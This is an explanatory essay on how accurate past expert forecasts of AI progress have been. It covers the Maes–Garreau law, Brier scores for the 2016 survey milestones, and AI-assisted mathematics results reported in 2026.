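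Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed. Both sets placed AI a similar number of years ahead, and they concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011, six of the nine have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set, although people answered the same way each time.

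If the failures do resemble the whole set, later predictors must have answered differently from earlier ones. But the resemblance isn't strong evidence, because it rests on comparing only 15 failures by eye.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

The Maes–Garreau law is a psychological explanation for early dates. According to the law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau.

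Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. About nine would do so if the predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, so the 12 are little evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives.

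A more direct test is whether older people predict much shorter waits. Under the law, someone who expects to live to 80 should predict AI in 50 years if they are 30, and in ten years if they are 70. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation.

In the 2022 survey, researchers who had spent longer in the field expected HLMI slightly later. The correlation was close to zero, and years in the field are only a stand-in for age, which AI Impacts didn't ask about. But the law predicts a strong effect in the other direction, and neither dataset contains one.

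### The conference surveys of 2009 and 2011

Surveys from around the time of Armstrong and Sotala's study gave later dates than "twenty years away". According to AI Impacts, Baum and colleagues' survey at the 2009 AGI conference had a median of 2040 for human-level AI, 31 years ahead. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at another conference in 2011. AI Impacts appears to list their survey under their institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with a median of 2050, 39 years ahead.

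Neither date has arrived, so we can't yet tell whether the respondents to these surveys were too optimistic. The 2009 group expected AI to pass an exam for nine-year-olds in 2030. Language models already pass much harder written exams, so that forecast was probably too late, even though the group was known for optimism. We can infer little from this about the same people's forecast for human-level AI, which requires much more than passing exams.

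MIRI considers most expert surveys on this question to be of little help because their sampling bias is so strong. In these two conference samples, the bias would probably make the dates too early, since AGI researchers also gave earlier dates than other AI researchers in the collected predictions.

### Why a constant distance isn't proof of error

If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all said that AI was twenty years away, the people in 1960 and 1980 were wrong about the date. That doesn't show that they reasoned badly, or that the people in 2000 were wrong too. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, the date by which it is 50% likely to have arrived stays the same number of years away until it arrives.

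That defence has a weakness, because long delays should also teach forecasters something about the yearly chance. Suppose Ines thought in 1957 that AI was equally likely to be easy, with a 50% chance of arriving every 10 years, or hard, with a 50% chance every 100 years. Her 50% date was then 26 years away. If AI hasn't arrived after 40 years, the probability that it is easy falls to

2⁻⁴ / (2⁻⁴ + 2^(−0.4)) ≈ 8%,

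and her 50% date is now about 89 years away. To keep saying "26 years", she would need to have seen enough progress in the meantime to offset the delay. Computers did improve enormously over those decades, so this is possible. But if forecasters gave the same wait without considering either the delay or the progress, their forecasts would contain little information. AI Impacts counts similar predictions over time as some evidence of this, though weaker than it looks.

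The forecast wait for HLMI has shrunk in every round of AI Impacts' survey, so recent surveys don't show a constant wait. The last two waits, 24 and 18 years, fall within Armstrong and Sotala's 16-to-25-year range, but that alone is no reason for suspicion, because any wait that shrinks from 45 years to zero has to pass through that range.

### How much to discount today's dates

Until an event happens, the only forecasts that can be shown to be wrong are those that were too early. Imagine 100 people in 1970 who each named a different year from 1980 to 2079. If HLMI arrived at the start of 2030, half of them would have been too early and half too late, so the group would have had no bias. Yet by the start of 2026, 46 of the forecasts would have failed, all because they were too early. Even a long list of failed predictions therefore can't establish that experts are biased.

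Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a person can within 20 years. They still can't after 66 years, so the real wait is at least 3.3 times as long as he predicted. The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years, and the wait so far has been about 1.1 times that. The 2024 survey predicted an 18-year wait for HLMI, until 2042. Multiplying that wait by Simon's ratio would move the date to about 2084, while Michie's ratio would move it only to about 2044. Both ratios will keep growing until human-level AI arrives, so neither gives an upper limit.

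Michie's poll is the better comparison for a survey, because it collected answers from many researchers instead of a few who were famous for their optimism. The early optimists' failures are also not fully independent of each other. Muehlhauser notes that many of the first AI researchers believed that whatever made a program excellent at chess would also explain the rest of human intelligence. If several people made the same mistake, their failures count as little more than one piece of evidence. Today's researchers have seen chess programs beat everyone without learning to do anything else, so they are unlikely to repeat that mistake, though they may share another.

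Armstrong and Sotala recommended greatly increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline. The record supports this better than adding a fixed delay to every forecast. For the 2024 survey, it would mean giving more probability to dates both well before and long after 2042. The failed forecasts since the 1950s most directly justify the later dates, but those forecasts were poor because experts lacked feedback, and that could lead experts to predict dates that are either too early or too late.

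## How forecasts of nearer milestones turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL yet, but the same researchers also predicted when AI would reach dozens of narrower milestones, and some of those dates have passed. They erred in both directions, expecting machines to master several computer games sooner than the public record shows and to need decades for mathematics that AI may already have done.

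### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome:

B = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)².

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

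Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and allowed labs one more year to show a result in public. He included only respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, because the others gave probabilities for fixed periods, the shortest of which was ten years.

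He judged that labs had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

To calculate the score, Levermore took the median respondent's three dates for each milestone, each with a probability attached. He used the highest probability whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. Readers can recalculate the score from his published verdicts.

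| Probability used | Milestones | Reached | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 6.80, an average of about 0.21 across the 32 milestones. Most of the total comes from the six milestones that labs reached despite a forecast of 10%: transcribing speech, making a video of a scene from a new angle, writing simple Python programs, explaining a computer's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

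Levermore also checked whether the forecasts were generally too early or too late. The score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if every wait had been 1.5 times shorter. He therefore found no general bias in either direction.

### The right number, but often the wrong tasks

Someone who knew only that labs would reach 10 of the 32 milestones could have roughly matched the forecasts' score of 0.21 by giving each milestone a 31% chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew in 2016 how many milestones labs would reach, but it shows that the forecasts gave little information about *which* tasks would come first.

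Levermore's rounding makes little difference, though he thought it might have penalised the respondents. Drawing straight lines between each milestone's median answers instead gives an expected total of 9.2 milestones and a Brier score of 0.22.

The respondents knew something about the order in which milestones would be reached. When Levermore randomly swapped the forecasts between milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the result happened to be worse than average. The average over all possible swaps is about 0.27, which is only slightly worse than the score of the real forecasts.

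Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected at producing text and code, but slower than expected at games and robotics. The straight-line probabilities show how large these differences were.

| Kind of milestone | Number | Expected by the cut-off | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Physical work with robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Answering questions, essays and Python | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
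| Everything else | 17 | 3.6 | 5 |

The total was close to the forecast because the errors in games and in text nearly cancelled out. The difference between the two groups is clear, although the groups are small and it is easy to find a pattern when sorting milestones after seeing the results. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within six years, but Levermore found no public evidence that they had.

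Other AI forecasters have had similar scores. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI researcher Miles Brundage gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 and found that he had done worse where he relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable a subfield was. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports that the site's AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and criticises a published Brier score of 0.237 for covering only a small subset of the questions. However, scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because some events are much easier to predict than others.

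### How much depends on the verdicts

Levermore called his verdicts somewhat subjective, and readers disputed some of them. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, the forum version of his post, one reader argued that AI could already explain its moves in a game. The reader cited a Meta AI that negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy, and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves until it began making illegal ones. Levermore counted this milestone as reached in his final table.

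Levermore's cut-off also fell a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. He declined to rescore the milestones for it because his criteria required a public result by February 2023. He had marked two language milestones as not reached: translating as well as a fluent amateur, and writing a good school essay. If he had counted both as reached, the number of milestones reached would have risen from 10 to 12 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for every milestone.

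Even a count of 12 would not show that the respondents were biased towards late dates. If the straight-line probabilities were right and the milestones were independent, the number reached would typically differ from 9.2 by about two. Milestones that depend on the same technology tend to arrive together, which makes larger differences more likely.

A better test became possible in the middle of 2026, when the ten-year forecasts from the other half of the 2016 sample came due. Those respondents tended to give later dates, so scoring their forecasts would show whether the later dates were more accurate.

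### The record to December 2026

The next table updates a selection of milestones. The 2016 forecast dates come from the combined curves in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and can differ from the medians Levermore used. "Too late" means that machines reached the milestone before its 50% date, and "too early" means that the date passed before machines reached the milestone.

| Milestone | 50% date | Evidence | Verdict |
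| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 (2016 survey) | No public result by February 2023 | Too early, unless labs could have done it and didn't try |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 (2016) | No public result by February 2023 | Probably too early |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 (2016) | Levermore counted it as reached by February 2023 | Too late |
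| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016) | Levermore said no in February 2023, just before GPT-4 | Probably about right |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Same | Probably too late; disputed |
| Truck driving | 2027 (2016) | Researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at about 2035 | Not due; looks too early |
| Retail sales | 2031 (2016) | Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a later date | Not due |
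| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 (2016) | AI now helps to prove famous open conjectures | Almost certainly too late |
| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | By 2028 (2023) | Only indirect evidence | Not due; unsettled |
| Fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 (2023) | Only indirect evidence | Not due; probably feasible |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 (2016), about 2045 (2023) | 722 AI manuscripts in October 2026, many unverified | Probably too late; disputed |
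| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 (2023) | Computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Too late if AI's share of the work counts; disputed |

How accurate the 2016 essay forecast was depends partly on which number we use. The curve combining respondents' forecasts gave 2026, about three years too late, but the median answer from respondents who were asked for a year was seven years, or 2023, which was nearly exact. The milestone also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. A model that writes an essay from scratch isn't copying, but schools now also use software that looks for machine-written text, and it is unclear from the 2016 wording whether that software counts as a plagiarism detector.

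The evidence on the two programming milestones from 2023, fine-tuning a model and building a payment site, is indirect. AI has helped to write very large programs, including the 17 million lines behind the Riemann proof. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, is a short, well-documented procedure. A payment site is a larger project that has to handle fraud, failed payments and security without a customer losing money, so a convincing demonstration would be harder to fake and harder to judge. Both forecast dates are more than a year away, so the forecasts can't be shown to be much too early until those dates pass without the milestones being met.

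### Games, driving and physical work

It is hard to confirm that a forecast was too early, because AI Impacts asked when tasks would become feasible, and a task can be feasible before anyone has publicly done it. A lab that has already succeeded at other computer games, for example, has little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Levermore says that his count of reached milestones is probably too low for this reason.

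This explanation is weaker for folding laundry and driving lorries, because a machine that did either well would be worth a lot of money. Respondents in 2016 expected laundry-folding to be feasible within about five and a half years. A year after that period ended, Levermore found no machine that met the standard. The standard includes speed, so a robot that took five minutes to fold a shirt perfectly would not meet it.

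Among the occupations, truck driving gives the clearest reason to be cautious about these forecasts. In 2016 researchers expected it to be automated in 11 years, and in 2023 they expected it to take about 12 more. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for surgeons and retail salespeople were also later in 2023 than in 2016, and that only the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. The later forecasts came from the same kind of experts with seven more years of evidence, though they don't prove that the earlier ones were wrong. A truck driver's job also includes securing loads, dealing with breakdowns and talking to customers, and the definition of FAOL covers all of these tasks.

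### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors seem to be in mathematics, though the evidence for this comes from results that are only weeks or months old. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

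Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. People also need to know that the program proves the right statement. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the logic and the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem matched the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separate checkers had then accepted the proof.

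Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* was more doubtful, reporting that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code stated the real problem. The comparison with Mathlib had confirmed that it did, so the communities' account is more reliable. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), colleagues of Alpöge at Anthropic then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines with Claude's help, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version on 26 November.

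The proof is therefore very probably correct, and the dispute is about how much of it was Claude's work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case that he understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. He therefore seems to have contributed much less to this proof than mathematicians usually do to their own, although the milestone can still be considered open if it requires AI to work alone.

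OpenAI has claimed a result that involved less human help but is less well confirmed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents an internal AI system's solution to another of the seven problems, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI says they can, with the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents working at once reached the solution after 88 hours and took another 17 to write and check it in Lean.

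OpenAI published that Lean version, so outsiders can examine it, but no independent verification like the one for the Riemann proof seems to have appeared. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own evaluation "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI's solution involves an outside force acting on the fluid. The company says two of the institute's official versions of the problem allow this. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times, they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

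The institute has not accepted a solution to either problem. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, and its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. However, AI Impacts asked when AI could solve such a problem, which doesn't depend on when the institute awards a prize.

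The milestone of proving publishable theorems is harder to judge. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 more, and that it had released about half of the results without full verification.

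Correct proofs can also be too minor for a top journal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). So outsiders have not verified the whole collection. The 2016 wording also requires a machine that works "routinely and autonomously" and comes up with the theorems itself, whereas OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already posed.

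These results make it likely that the mathematics forecasts were about two decades too late. The respondents may still have been reasonable in 2023, because a forecast of 50% within 27 years implies, on a simple curve, about an 8% chance within the first three. The two mathematics milestones also count as little more than one surprise, since a system that can solve a famous problem can probably prove ordinary theorems too.

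Other forecasters seem to have made a smaller error in the same direction. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035.

### Dating things that had already happened

Some of the researchers' errors were about what AI could already do. AI Impacts kept every 2016 milestone in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, whether or not it thought AI had already reached it. Eight months before the 2023 survey, Levermore had judged that AI had reached ten of them. The 2023 respondents still gave future dates for all ten, which included winning at poker, writing simple Python and answering factual questions with the help of the internet. The reader who disputed Levermore's verdicts called the 2022 answers on milestones "total garbage".

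Part of the explanation is the survey's method. The survey asks how many years it will take until a task is feasible, which suggests that it isn't feasible yet. The fitted curves also start at zero on the day of the survey, so the 50% date can't fall in the past, even for a respondent who thinks machines can already do the task. If half the respondents think that machines can already do something and the other half expect it in ten years, the published date will be a few years in the future.

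Strict readings of the milestones explain some of the rest. Answering factual questions "better than an expert" is a high standard if a single bad mistake counts as failure. Many respondents had also probably not checked what AI could already do. AI Impacts assigned the milestones at random, so a specialist in robotics might have had to judge the state of machine translation.

These answers are a poor test of foresight because the milestones had already been reached. But they matter for HLMI, because someone who places existing abilities three years in the future may also be relying on an outdated picture of AI in their other forecasts. If that were the only mistake, it would make an HLMI forecast about three years too late, which is small compared with the differences between question formats. The effect would be larger if respondents had also underestimated how fast AI was improving, since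 that error grows with the length of the forecast.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's results

Some questions in the institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, have since been resolved. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on these questions overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The tournament had asked them to forecast the best AI scores by mid-2025 on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had put the chance of scores as high as those actually achieved at between 7% and 20%, and experts had put it at between 21% and 44%.

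AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On this one question, the experts' Brier score of (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 was slightly better than the superforecasters' (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, but both were much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

The institute's newer expert panel has also underestimated progress, over a much shorter period. Its median forecast for the best 2026 score on a hard coding benchmark was 14%, and a model has already scored 33%. The best score can't fall, so the forecast was too low even though the year isn't over.

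These results differ from Levermore's, which showed errors in both directions, and the difference is probably due to the kinds of task being forecast. All five of the institute's questions are about written tests with clear answers, and none is about a physical task such as folding laundry. The 2016 respondents had also been too cautious about written tests of this kind.

### From milestones to all tasks and all jobs

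Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are not necessarily too late as well, because the milestones are not a fair sample of all human work. AI Impacts needed tasks that it could describe in a few lines and that respondents could imagine a machine doing. In 2016, respondents expected 20 of the 32 within ten years. Benchmarks are even less representative, because their designers want tests on which models can make progress, and companies then work to raise their scores, with less effort going to work that nobody has turned into a test.

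The average error across tasks is also the wrong measure for judging HLMI forecasts, because HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last task. Suppose all human work consisted of ten tasks, and forecasters expected machines to do nine of them by 2040 and the tenth by 2045. They would then expect HLMI in 2045. If machines actually did the nine in 2030 and the tenth in 2060, the task forecasts would be 7.5 years too late on average, but the HLMI forecast would be 15 years too early.

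The distant milestones are more informative about HLMI than the near ones. The 2023 respondents placed mathematics among the last obstacles to HLMI, but machines now seem to have overcome it before the others. If the respondents were right about everything else, machines would be able to do the last remaining task on the list, writing a machine-learning paper, by about 2042, and HLMI could come a few years sooner than they forecast.

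The weak point is "everything else", which includes physical work in cramped and unfamiliar places, such as wiring a house. Forecasts for physical work have tended to be too early. The list also has only 39 tasks, and the last task that machines learn to do may be one that nobody thought to include.

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the Riemann proof. He argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. If he is right, better AI research would speed up progress on every other task, and forecasts for physical work could turn out too late after all. The size of this effect depends on how much work can be checked as easily as mathematics. Lean can reject a thousand bad proofs with very little computation, so a model can keep trying until one passes. A surgeon's mistakes harm patients and may take months to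 show. Much of AI research lies between these cases, because researchers can quickly test whether a program runs but not whether a question deserves a year of work.

Mathematics also shows that AI can do a central task of an occupation without doing the whole job. Proving theorems is the most famous part of a mathematician's work, and AI now does some of it faster than anyone can read the results. OpenAI says that an average result in its October release took computing equal to about three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries, which ran to about 40 pages, overwhelming to go through. People still had to find out which results were new and which mattered. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands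 the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's attempt to explain it had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete, even with AI's help.

A mathematician's job therefore can't yet be fully automated, even if AI has reached the milestone that seemed to define it. The same may be true of an AI researcher's job, which the 2023 respondents expected to be automated later than the Millennium Prize problems would be solved.

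Software tasks give a rough measure of how far AI is from automating whole jobs. In April 2026 the best AI system could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to about an hour and a half. A working year is roughly 1,800 hours, which is 1,200 times as long, or about ten doublings. Newer systems have probably narrowed that gap. But a year in a job isn't one long task with a clear end, and a system that can finish longer projects can't necessarily choose them, drop the bad ones and answer for the results.

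Levermore warns that accuracy on near milestones may not predict accuracy on distant ones. Physical and open-ended milestones, such as wiring a house or running a research project from the choice of question to the final paper, would provide the best evidence about the last jobs to be automated, but few of their forecast dates have arrived.
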